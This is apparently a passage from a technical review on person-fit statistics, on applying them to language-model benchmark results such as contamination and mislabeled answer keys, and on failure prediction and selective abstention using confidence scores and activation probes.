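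*Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* (2025) proposes estimating everything in one step, using a model with a separate component for a chosen type of aberrant answering, such as random responses. This reduces how much aberrant patterns distort the estimate of normal answering, but the tester must choose the type in advance. A detector of unusual activations needs a trusted reference set because aberrant examples can distort its estimate of normal activations in the same way.

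Even a clean reference group may be the wrong one for a given person. In Kikumi Tatsuoka's research, some students' answers misfit when compared with beginners' answers but fit when compared with near-masters'. Suppose beginners find items 1 to 3 easier than items 4 to 6, while near-masters find the reverse. A student who gets only items 4 to 6 right has nine Guttman errors by the beginners' order, the maximum possible, and none by the near-masters' order. Misfit therefore depends on the comparison group as well as the person's answers, and a flag means little until the tester has said which group was used and why.

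### From an improbable pattern to an invalid score

A person-fit statistic measures only how improbable a pattern of answers is, but testers want to know whether they can trust the score. A flag is a reason to distrust the score only if three more things are true. First, the tester must be able to rule out chance and a faulty model, leaving the explanation that the person answered differently from how the model assumes. Second, this difference must have moved the score appreciably away from the person's real ability. Third, the error must matter for the decision that depends on the score.

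False alarms and wrong models undermine the first of these steps. The second fails when a strong test taker slips on one very easy item. That slip can raise outfit far above its normal range, though it lowers the score by only one mark.

Many causes can produce the same pattern of answers. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* quotes Benjamin Wright's 1977 list: "guessing, cheating, sleeping, fumbling, plodding, and cultural bias". A person who misses the easy half of a test and gets the hard half right may have obtained the answers to the hard questions, in which case the score is too high. The person may instead have been too anxious to think clearly during the opening questions, which would make the score too low. Or their school may have taught the advanced topics first, and the score could be a fair count of what they know. The statistic has the same value in all three cases, so the tester can't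 use it to decide whether to lower the score, raise it or leave it alone.

A good fit does not show that a score is valid. There is only one way to get every item right, so a perfect score always has the same response pattern, whether the person knew the answers or copied them. Person fit therefore can't detect a cheat who gets everything right. Most cheats score lower, but those with perfect scores gain the most. Investigators also need other evidence, and person fit is only one of five statistical approaches to test fraud in a 2018 list that Sinharay cites.

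An odd response pattern can reveal something about the person without casting doubt on the answers. *Asymptotically Corrected Person Fit Statistics for Multidimensional Constructs with Simple Structure* (Hong, Lin and Cheng, 2021) mentions research that used person fit to help clinicians screen for subtypes of suicide. Some people at risk don't show the typical pattern of symptoms, and discarding their answers as invalid would remove information the clinician needs.

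Despite these limits, person fit can be useful, because misfit sometimes predicts a measure that does not come from the test answers. Henk van der Flier, who devised the U3 statistic, found this in a study of test takers in Kenya and Tanzania. His finding is better evidence of practical value than a simulation, in which the researcher creates the misfit. But it doesn't show why misfit predicted the outside measure. Unfamiliar language, different schooling or low motivation could each disturb the answers and also affect that measure.

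*Careless responding detection revisited* cites one experimental study and two simulation studies that support using lz to find careless respondents. But even if lz separates careless people from careful ones, a low value does not by itself show carelessness, because in a group that also includes cheats and anxious people, it could belong to any of them.

### Adding response times

To narrow down the cause, testers need evidence from outside the pattern of right and wrong answers. Survey designers can include an item that tells people which option to choose. Computer-based tests can also record how long a person spends on each question. Response times are a form of process data, meaning a record of how someone produced an answer. A person who answers a long question in two seconds has probably not read it. If such answers are mostly wrong, the person was probably guessing, but if nearly all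 are right, they may have seen the questions before.

Chen and colleagues used response times to deal with the contaminated calibration described above. They first group people with similar data using K-means clustering, which needs no labelled examples, and count the group that takes longer on average as making an effort. They estimate the item properties from that group alone and use these cleaner estimates to compute lz*. Anyone with an lz* above −1.645 counts as making an effort. One version applies lz* to everyone, and the other applies it only to people the clustering marked as suspect, who can then be reclassified as making an effort.

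The simulations covered 500 to 2,000 people and tests of 15 to 50 four-option items, with 200 runs for each combination of settings. Either 20 or 40 percent of people made less than full effort. They gave up on at most a quarter of the items in the mild condition and on half to three quarters in the severe one. K-means estimated the item properties more accurately. When people had given up on many items, it also improved precision, the share of people labelled as making an effort who really were.

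The task was easier under the assumption that times for answers given without effort came from one distribution for every person and item, while times for real attempts depended on the person's speed and the item. Some real test takers daydream over a question before guessing, and clustering by time could put them in the group that defines normal effort. It could also put fast readers and experts in the low-effort group because they answer quickly. Response times are better evidence of how someone arrived at an answer than the pattern of answers is, but they too have several possible causes.

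### What testers can do about a flag

In 1985 Richard Smith described four possible responses to a flag, which *Person Fit Statistics* quotes with approval. One is to withhold the score and retest the person. This is the safest response when the cause is unknown and the stakes are high, because the tester doesn't have to decide whether the person cheated or was anxious. It is also the most expensive, and because so many flags are false alarms, it will make many honest people take a second test.

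If the pattern suggests a cause, the tester can correct the score instead. For someone who ran out of time, this means dropping the unanswered items at the end and estimating ability from the rest. The tester can also report a separate ability estimate for each part of the test on which the person's answers fit the model. This suits a student who is strong in one topic and weak in another, because a single number would not describe their ability in either topic.

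The tester can also decide the error is too small to matter and do nothing. On the six-item test used earlier, a slip that lowers the score from 4 to 3 lowers the estimated ability from 1.1 to 0, which could easily change a decision. On a test with ten items at each of those six difficulties, a slip that lowers the score from 31 to 30 lowers the estimate by only 0.11. The standard error is about 0.33, three times as large, so the tester could reasonably ignore the slip however improbable it was.

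## Person-fit applied to the answers of language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. The formulas for person-fit apply to it without change if each model is treated as a test taker and each question as an item. But the results are meaningful only if test takers find roughly the same items hard, as the formulas assume. If models and people find different questions hard, a model can fit the human order of difficulty badly while answering just as other models do.

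### Human difficulty and model difficulty

An early sign of such a difference came from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. To rule out leaked questions, *GAOKAO-EVAL* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested only models released before the June 2024 exam, and 54 experienced examiners marked the written answers. The models' scores barely fell as the questions got harder. A Rasch curve fitted to the scores had an R² of about −0.2, which is worse than the R² of 0 from ignoring difficulty and predicting the average score for every question. The difficulty scale combined human ratings with comparisons by language models, though its correlation with the judgment of human experts was as high as 0.94.

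Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used a difficulty scale based entirely on student results. They gave 18 models 1,053 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment and from Cambridge English exams. If the same questions were hard for models and students, a model would put more probability on the right option when more students chose it, but this was only weakly true. The correlation was highest on intermediate-level English reading, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On some fourth-grade history questions it was negative, so some models put more probability on the right answer when the question was harder for children. Larger models did not match the students' order of difficulty any better than small ones.

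Many models would misfit when compared with a human reference group merely because they are not people. This may be useful to an examiner, and *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) proposes using IRT to detect AI cheating on multiple-choice tests. But misfit that shows only that the answers came from a machine doesn't help in deciding whether to trust it.

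### Models that ignore difficulty

The alternative is to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, using 71 models' answers to 1,100 medical exam questions on 11 topics and a two-parameter IRT model, which is the three-parameter model without guessing. On this scale, a hard question is one that most models get wrong, so models as a group follow the difficulty order by construction. Individual models can deviate from this order, but most of their answers were predictable. With difficulties estimated from 57 of the models, the researchers correctly predicted 83.3 percent of the other models' answers to held-out questions.

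Most of the 15 weakest models did worse at each step up in difficulty, which Luo and colleagues call difficulty-sensitive responding. Mistral 7B Instruct fell from 73.1 percent on the easiest questions to 2.6 percent on the hardest. Four of the 15 were difficulty-insensitive. One of them, a version of CodeLlama 7B for programmers, got 9.6 percent of easy questions right and 13.7 percent of medium ones. Success on hard questions is a good reason to trust a model on easy ones if the model is difficulty-sensitive, but a much weaker one otherwise.

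However, CodeLlama is a poor example of a distinct way of answering. It got only 14.8 percent right overall, and replies in the wrong format were scored as errors, so some of its failures may have had nothing to do with medicine. A model that mostly guesses or mostly breaks the format will have nearly flat scores across the difficulty levels, and which level has the highest score will be a matter of chance.

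Some strong models also showed reversals. Codex-mini, third in the overall ranking, got 88.5 percent on the easiest questions and 98.1 percent on the next easiest. But 15 of the 26 highest-ranked models did better on the second level than on the first, some by only half a percentage point. When models from many companies show the same reversal, a few faulty questions at the easiest level are at least as likely to be the cause as a peculiarity of each model.

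Luo and colleagues also computed a person-fit statistic, Zh, which standardizes the log-likelihood as lz does. They counted a model as misfitting on a topic when Zh was below −1.96. Misfit occurred at every level of accuracy but was especially common among weak models, particularly those that got three or more very hard questions right. They attribute these correct answers to the format of the questions, but guessing would explain them just as well. If a topic has twelve very hard questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random has a 61 percent chance of getting at least three right. The two-parameter model does not account for guessing, so some of these flags may be the same false alarms that the Rasch model produces for weak human test takers.

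### Answers that are too predictable

Models' answers can also differ from human answers by being too regular. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer a Korean survey as 1,300 invented people, each with a written description of their age, education, work and family. The 14 questions asked how well the person could do tasks such as sending a file or scanning for malware, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The difficulty scale came from 6,245 real adults who had answered the same questions. Because self-ratings have no right or wrong answers, the study used an extended Rasch model, which predicts how likely each rating is from the person's skill and the difficulty of the task.

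The researchers computed infit for each question over all respondents, instead of for each person over all questions. For 12 of the 14 questions, the language model's answers had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, so their squared surprises were about half to two thirds as large as the Rasch model predicts. Infit for the real adults ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. The invented people's higher skill levels don't account for the gap, because simulated respondents with the same skill levels had an average infit of 0.88. The other two questions, both about malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78 because the language model's answers made malware scanning far harder than real people found it.

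Repeated runs gave a similar result. When the researchers ran 200 of the invented people three times each, the variance in each one's estimated skill across runs was only a little over a third of what the Rasch model implies. They attribute this to the description almost determining the answer.

A detector that flags only disordered answers will miss this overfit, because more mechanical answers appear to fit better. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether answers to a set of questions agree with one another, did not reveal it either. Alpha was about 0.94 for the model and 0.94 to 0.97 for the adults, although the model chose the lowest rating at most 0.3 percent of the time and the adults chose it 14 to 21 percent of the time.

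Adding a cutoff for low infit would not solve the problem for individual respondents. On the seven questions about computers, infit was below 0.70 for 43 percent of the invented people and 38 percent of the real ones. On the seven about mobile devices, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. The excess regularity was clear only when the researchers pooled more than a thousand respondents. Song and Hong describe low infit as a sign of a discrepancy, not as a detector of artificial answers.

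### Contamination as misfit

A model is contaminated if its training data included questions from the benchmark. Like a student who has seen the exam, it may have memorized the answers to questions that would otherwise be too hard for it, and its results should then misfit in the same way as the student's.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, look for such successes one at a time. They fit a two-parameter model to the results of 18 language models, which makes the difficulty scale model-derived, and compute a residual for each model on each question:

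r = (X − P) / √(P(1 − P))

X and P mean the same as in the formula for outfit, the average of r² over a test. A right answer has a residual of 1 if its predicted probability was 50 percent, and 5.7 if it was 3 percent.

To test the method, the researchers changed some wrong answers to right ones and ranked all the results by their residuals. When the predictions came from the original data, the residuals detected the altered results with an AUROC above 0.995. Detection was weaker, though still better than chance, when the researchers refitted the model to the altered data, because the false successes distorted the estimates of ability and difficulty.

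The test was also easy, because the researchers planted the successes in weak models' answers to hard questions, where a right answer is most surprising. If a leak instead helped a strong model with a question it had an even chance of answering correctly, the residual would be only 1.

Suspicious results in the real data are harder to interpret. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the 18 models, correctly answered a specialized question about genetic disorders although its predicted chance of doing so was about 3 percent. Li and colleagues present this as a possible but unverified case of contamination, since a model can also guess a multiple-choice answer. Some lucky answers are inevitable among the 14,400 results from 18 models answering 800 questions with known answers. If 1,000 of those results had a 3 percent chance of being right, about 30 would be right without contamination.

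A model's agreement with a wrong answer key is better evidence than a right answer to a hard question, which ability could explain. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched seven benchmarks for wrong keys, using 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions. For each question, it fitted one curve in which the chance of agreeing with the key rises toward 1 as ability increases, and another in which it falls toward 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, so the key may be wrong. Of the 200 questions with the clearest signal, 95 percent were mislabeled, according to reference judgments that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' assessments.

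The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the apparently wrong keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. It is a reward model, which scores other models' answers by how good people would find them. The method partly causes low agreement by selecting keys that strong models reject, but that doesn't explain why one reward model differs so much from the others.

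Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The benchmarks may have leaked into the 40 million pairs of answers in the model's training data, or its developers may have optimized it too closely for these benchmarks. It is impossible to tell which from the answers alone, and the model may also share the preferences that produced the bad labels. As with a flag on a human test, the anomaly is a reason to investigate, in this case by inspecting the training data.

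Comparing models with one another doesn't reveal contamination that they all share. If every model has memorized a question, the question looks easy and no model has a large residual on it. Uncontaminated models for comparison can also be scarce. In a data set of 12 models that Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model whose training predated the benchmark.

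They therefore compared each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to reworded ones. A model that has memorized the original wording should do worse on the new version. Rewording can also make a question harder for every model, so they subtracted the drop for a model trained without leaked questions. The method detected 62 to 86 percent of models deliberately trained on leaked questions, depending on the type of leak, but none of those trained on the reworded versions. Among 47 public models, switching to the reworded questions left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997.

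### Many questions or one answer

All of these methods need results on many questions, and their conclusions are mostly about a model or a group of questions. These conclusions can help people decide where to use a model. In the medical study by Luo and colleagues, Kimi K2 had an estimated ability of 2.04 on communicating with patients, compared with 1.05 for GPT-5, the overall leader. But Kimi K2's ability on questions about the lungs and kidneys was only 0.58, so a hospital that knew this might use another model for those topics.

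A user of a deployed system has to decide whether to trust one answer, and person-fit statistics don't work on a test of one question. The score on such a test is either perfect or zero, so U1 is undefined and the Rasch estimate of ability is plus or minus infinity. An ability estimate from an earlier benchmark could replace it, but lz would then have only two possible values, one for a right answer and one for a wrong one. Someone would have to mark the answer to know which value applies, and then the user would no longer need the statistic.

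The residuals of Li and colleagues have the same limitation, even though each concerns a single answer. Computing a residual requires X, whether the answer was right, and P, which depends on how other models did on the same question. Neither is available for a new question from a user. Even if someone could estimate the question's difficulty, P would only give the chance that a model of this ability answers it correctly. That chance is the same whichever answer the model gives, so P can't distinguish a correct answer from a fabricated one. A detector for single answers needs information that varies with the answer and is available before anyone has marked it, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer or the activations behind it.

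## Failure prediction and selective prediction

Failure prediction ranks a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, using the model's confidence or any other score available before anyone has marked the answers. In selective prediction, the system gives an answer if that score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by referring the question to a person.

### Coverage and selective risk

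Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, also lowers the risk.

Suppose a model answers five questions, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. A system that gives only the top two has a coverage of 40 percent and a risk of zero. Adding the third answer raises the risk to 33 percent, and adding the fourth lowers it to 25 percent. With all five, the risk is 40 percent, the model's ordinary error rate.

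Plotted, these points form the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve, or AURC, is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.20 in this example, and lower is better. A random ranking would give about 0.40, and a ranking with both wrong answers last would give 0.13. Even this perfect ranking doesn't reach zero, because a system that answers nearly everything has to give some wrong answers. Some researchers therefore report the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, or 0.07 here.

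The AURC includes levels of coverage that a particular user would never choose. A hospital whose doctors can review a tenth of its scans needs to know the risk at 90 percent coverage, and the score with the best AURC may not have the lowest risk at that level.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

The best threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with an abstention. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s, gives the answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1, an abstention cost c and a right answer cost nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Answering is the cheaper choice when 1 − p is no more than c, so the system should answer when

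p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a review by a doctor, c is 0.05, and the system should give only diagnoses that are at least 95 percent likely to be right. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general threshold, a / (a + b), where a is what the user gains when the system withholds a wrong answer and b is what the user gains when it gives a right one. If a is nine times b, the threshold is 0.9.

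The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knows this probability in practice. Softmax confidence is only an estimate of it, and is often too high. A tester can instead choose the threshold from results, without treating the confidence score as a probability. The tester marks a sample of answers as right or wrong, finds the loosest threshold that keeps the sample's error rate below a target, and uses it from then on.

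Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested a threshold meant to keep the error rate within 15 percent on images from a hundred classes. The threshold worked on new images from the same source, but the error rate could exceed the target on images corrupted with, for instance, noise or blur. A threshold chosen on familiar inputs is therefore least reliable when a model is moving outside its competence.

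### How many flags are right

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A detector flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. That makes 80 true flags and 90 false ones, so 47 percent of the 170 flags are correct. If the system withholds every flagged answer, 830 remain, of which 20 are wrong. Coverage is 83 percent, and the risk has fallen from 10 percent to 2.4 percent.

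The same detector gives very different results when errors are rarer:

| Wrong answers | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 1,000 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.002% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row, but catching one error takes more work as errors become rarer. A reviewer has to check about 2 flagged answers per error caught when a tenth of the answers are wrong, 13 when a hundredth are, and 1,250 when one in 10,000 is. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the reviews are worthwhile only if an error costs more than that many reviews. A catastrophic failure may cost more than 1,250 reviews, but few organizations could keep reviewing at that rate for long. To cut the false flags in the last row to about ten per error caught,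 the detector would have to flag only one right answer in a thousand.

For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold loosens. On handwritten digits, where 1.7 percent of the classifier's answers were wrong, softmax confidence had a near-perfect AUROC but an area of only 0.48. On images from a hundred classes, where 21 percent were wrong, the AUROC was lower but the area was higher, at 0.62.

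### Wrong, overconfident and unfamiliar

Failure prediction, calibration and out-of-distribution detection are different tasks, and a score can do well at any one of them and badly at another. Researchers often treat them as versions of one task because all three seem to help a user decide when to trust a model.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Failure prediction depends only on how the scores rank the answers. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulates two models that give identical answers. The first model's confidence is the true probability p that its answer is right, and the second's is 0.9 + 0.1p, which never falls below 90 percent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model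 and 0.45 for the second. Both had an AUROC of 0.82, because 0.9 + 0.1p ranks the answers in the same order as p.

Conversely, a model that is right half the time and reports 50 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, as Subramani and colleagues note, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between two answers.

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is unlike the training data, not whether the answer is likely to be correct. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with inputs that are single numbers drawn from two bell curves, one for each class. If the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centers at −2 and 2, an input of 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, so a classifier can only guess. Yet inputs near 0 are not unusual, being about a quarter as common as those near a center. An input of 8 almost certainly belongs to the class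 centered at 2, if it belongs to either, but inputs near 8 are about 65 million times rarer than those near 2. Chow's rule therefore rejects 0 and accepts 8, while an out-of-distribution detector does the reverse.

Accepting 8 is correct if it is an extreme member of the upper class, but a mistake if it belongs to a class that was not in the model's training data, because then no answer the model can give is right. Jaeger and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts apes from bears and is shown a picture of a breed of ape it was not trained on. It may well label the animal correctly. The usual way of scoring out-of-distribution detectors would still give a detector credit for flagging that picture, and for accepting a picture of a familiar kind of animal that the classifier mislabeled.

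A classifier can be badly calibrated on out-of-distribution inputs and still have confidence scores that help detect them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was badly calibrated on random noise, because it was highly confident in answers that could not be right. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so its confidence separated the digits from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

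Improving one of these abilities can also harm another. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with several methods designed for calibration or out-of-distribution detection and measured how well the networks' confidence predicted failures. On images in 100 classes, focal loss, a calibration method, cut one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.0 to 5.7 percentage points, but its AUROC for predicting failures stayed at about 0.85. Label smoothing, another calibration method, lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81 on images in 10 classes. ODIN, a popular out-of-distribution score, had an AUROC of 0.69 on the 100-class images, compared with 0.85 for plain softmax confidence.

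Zhu and colleagues say calibration methods do harm because they reduce overconfidence by lowering the model's confidence in nearly every answer, including easy ones it got right. This narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

### The softmax baseline

Softmax confidence became the standard baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on images, text and speech in 2016. It detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and 0.96 for a model that labeled the words of newspaper articles by part of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel expected later methods to surpass it, but two large comparisons in 2022 found that none of the methods tested did so consistently.

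Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from four research fields on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tumor tissue and house numbers. They tested each score on pictures like those in training, corrupted pictures, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Softmax confidence, including a version that averages 50 runs of the network with random parts switched off, was the best score or close to it on all types of pictures except new classes.

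One of the alternatives was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a network's activations are from those typical of the training classes. It did worse than softmax confidence on familiar wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 0.188 compared with 0.086 on the same type of network. It did slightly better than softmax confidence, at 0.049 compared with 0.053, when a network trained on house numbers received pictures of animals and vehicles. This kind of distance is therefore most useful for inputs so unlike the training data that any answer would be wrong.

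Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting a classifier's errors, including softmax confidence, on six sets of medical images that ranged from tissue slides to photographs of the retina. Softmax confidence had an AUROC above 0.75 on every set, and none of the other scores consistently beat it. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 20 percent of right answers, the scores still missed a large share of errors on most sets. TrustScore, which uses the network's activations, compares an image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class. It did well on some sets but badly on two, because the network's activations did not clearly separate the classes there.

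The two groups disagree about which metric to use. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the AURC because users care how many wrong answers get through, and improving either the classifier or the detector can reduce that number. Their best example is ConfidNet, a second network that reads a classifier's activations and estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. ConfidNet had beaten the averaged softmax score on AUROC. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so fewer errors got through overall. On a hundred-class image dataset, the averaged score had the lower (better) AURC, at 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid the AURC because it also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a more accurate classifier can make a mediocre detector look good. Comparing all scores on the same answers from the same model removes this problem.

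Chow's rule helps to explain why softmax confidence is so hard to beat. Under this rule, the ideal score is the probability that the answer is right. Softmax confidence already estimates that probability, because the usual training method penalizes a classifier least, on average, when its softmax output equals the true probabilities. Another score can do better only where softmax confidence misranks answers.

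Newer results for images are mixed. Capelli and colleagues' 2025 activation score also did worse than softmax confidence on ordinary errors. But in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, a 2026 study of an object detector, internal features nearly always improved the ranking of errors. Zhu and colleagues report that failure prediction improves when training looks for network weights that can shift slightly without making right answers wrong. This training widens the gap between the classifier's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, which raises the baseline that an activation score has to beat.

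### The test for an internal signal

A detector that reads activations is useful for selective prediction if and only if adding it to the output confidence lowers the selective risk at the same coverage on the same answers.

Suppose 200 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong and it has to give 800 of them. Selecting by output confidence alone lets through 80 wrong answers, a risk of 10 percent. Selecting by an activation score alone lets through 96, or 12 percent, and combining the two lets through 64, or 8 percent. The activation score passes the test because adding it to output confidence lowers the risk, even though it is the weaker score on its own. If the combination also let through 80, the activation score would fail, however high its AUROC.

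The result is only as reliable as the baseline used for comparison. When a classifier's confidences are very high, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, which loses their order. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.95 to 0.86 for one network on a ten-class image dataset. A new method could appear to gain nine points there only because of this rounding error. The combination also needs testing on answers not used to fit it, since a probe with thousands of activations as inputs can fit patterns that exist only in its training examples.

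### Output confidence in language models

The baseline is less obvious for a language model, because the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) and there are several ways to turn these into one confidence for the whole answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared three of them on multiple-choice questions, using five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The first two were the average and the total log-probability of an answer's tokens. The third was self-verification, in which the same model judges whether its chosen answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of "True" as the next token.

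On difficult science questions, self-verification raised the AUROC of Qwen-7B from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.89. With the error rate capped at 10 percent, the model could answer only 1 percent of the questions using average log-probability, but 46 percent using self-verification. On questions about common misconceptions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.59 to 0.67. The AUROC of TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell from 0.56 to 0.36 on these questions, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones.

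Much of the improvement depends on the weak baseline. The total log-probability, which needs no second query, let Qwen-7B answer 33 percent of the science questions at the same error limit. On the misconceptions it had an AURC of 0.27, compared with 0.37 for self-verification. However, the total and the average can favor different answers, and Phalod scored each method on the answers that method chose, so part of the total's advantage may come from choosing better answers rather than ranking them better. The same problem arose with ConfidNet.

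### Entropy and a correctness probe

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the added-value test in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of three sets, one on general knowledge and two on medicine and biology. Their main output score was semantic entropy, which they computed from ten extra answers per question. It is zero when all ten mean the same thing. The internal score came from a correctness probe, which uses the model's activations at the end of the question to predict whether the answer will be right.

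The probe was meant to detect confident errors. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to the general-knowledge questions had an entropy of zero, and some of these were wrong. No entropy threshold can separate tied answers. If 300 answers have zero entropy and 45 of them are wrong, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 300, for a risk of 15 percent. The probe gave the tied answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

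The table shows the excess AURC on the general-knowledge questions, where lower is better.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.138 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.073 |

Adding the probe halved the excess for Qwen but made the ranking slightly worse for Llama and Ministral. Across all three question sets, the combination beat semantic entropy in 7 of 12 cases. Adding the probe to the average log-probability, a weaker baseline, improved the ranking in 9 of 12. With about 150 test questions per case, many of the differences are small enough to be noise.

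A combination should rarely do worse than one of its parts, since it can ignore a part that doesn't help. The five losses here probably occurred because Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe. The probe performs better on those questions than on new ones, so the combination gives it too much weight. On one set of medical questions, the probe for Ministral had an AUROC of only 0.57, and adding it to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but call it mild. Fitting the combination on separate questions might turn some of the losses into gains.

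Even a clear gain from this probe would not be evidence of internal inconsistency. The probe reads the activations before the model starts its answer, so it can learn which types of question the model tends to answer badly, but it can't detect a disagreement with a particular answer, which is a different kind of signal. The study's baselines also don't include a classifier given only the text of the question, the control that Kazei used.

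### Comparing abstention at the same coverage

Some developers train language models to decide for themselves when to say "I don't know". These models are hard to compare with a system that uses a threshold, because they may answer very different numbers of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy and another that answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. Of all questions, the first model answers 4.95 percent correctly and 0.05 percent incorrectly, while the second answers 72 percent correctly and 8 percent incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also be 99 percent accurate on the 5 percent of questions it is surest about.

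Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold until both systems answer the same share of questions, and compare their risks. At equal coverage, a system can have a lower risk only if it answers better or chooses better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a system built on it withholds 300 answers, 240 of which would have been wrong. The remaining 700 answers include 160 errors, a risk of 23 percent. If training also corrects a net 50 of the original errors, 110 remain, and the risk is 16 percent.

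TruthRL is a training method that gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, the original model would have been wrong on 84.3 percent of the questions where the TruthRL model abstained. A threshold on semantic entropy did just as well, at 84.6 percent, while average log-probability reached only 59.5 percent. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. Comparing it only with log-probability would have made it look especially good at recognizing its own errors.

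This led Zhang and colleagues to train models purely for accuracy and leave abstention to a separate score. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy and a probe on the hidden state ranked the same answers at the same coverage, so the comparison is fair, but it covers only replacing entropy with the probe, not combining the two. Before the accuracy training, the average risk with the probe was 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher than with entropy, depending on the coverage. Afterward it was 1.1 to 3.0 points lower.

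The training had made the models more accurate but had often weakened the confidence signals in their output, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it to each trained model, using newly graded answers. This suggests that activations are most useful when training has distorted the model's output confidence and new labels are available. Improving the answers reduced risk more than the choice of score did. Accuracy training lowered the risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points.

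Making better use of a model's output confidence can account for much of an apparent gain from using its activations. Subramani and colleagues tested six language models on three tasks, comparing probes on the activations with the raw probability of the output and with versions of that probability adjusted to match past accuracy. They used each score to decide which answers to trust, applying the cost-based threshold described above, and rated the decisions from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), averaged over all cost ratios.

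| Task | Raw probability | Best adjusted probability | Best activation-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement over the raw probability came from the adjustment, which uses no activations. An adjustment that keeps answers in the same order can't change the selective risk at a given coverage. It only moves scores to the correct side of a loss-based threshold. The further gain from activations, from 0.01 on summaries to 0.10 on tool calls, is the part that could reflect a better ranking.

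## Activations that are unusual for the output given

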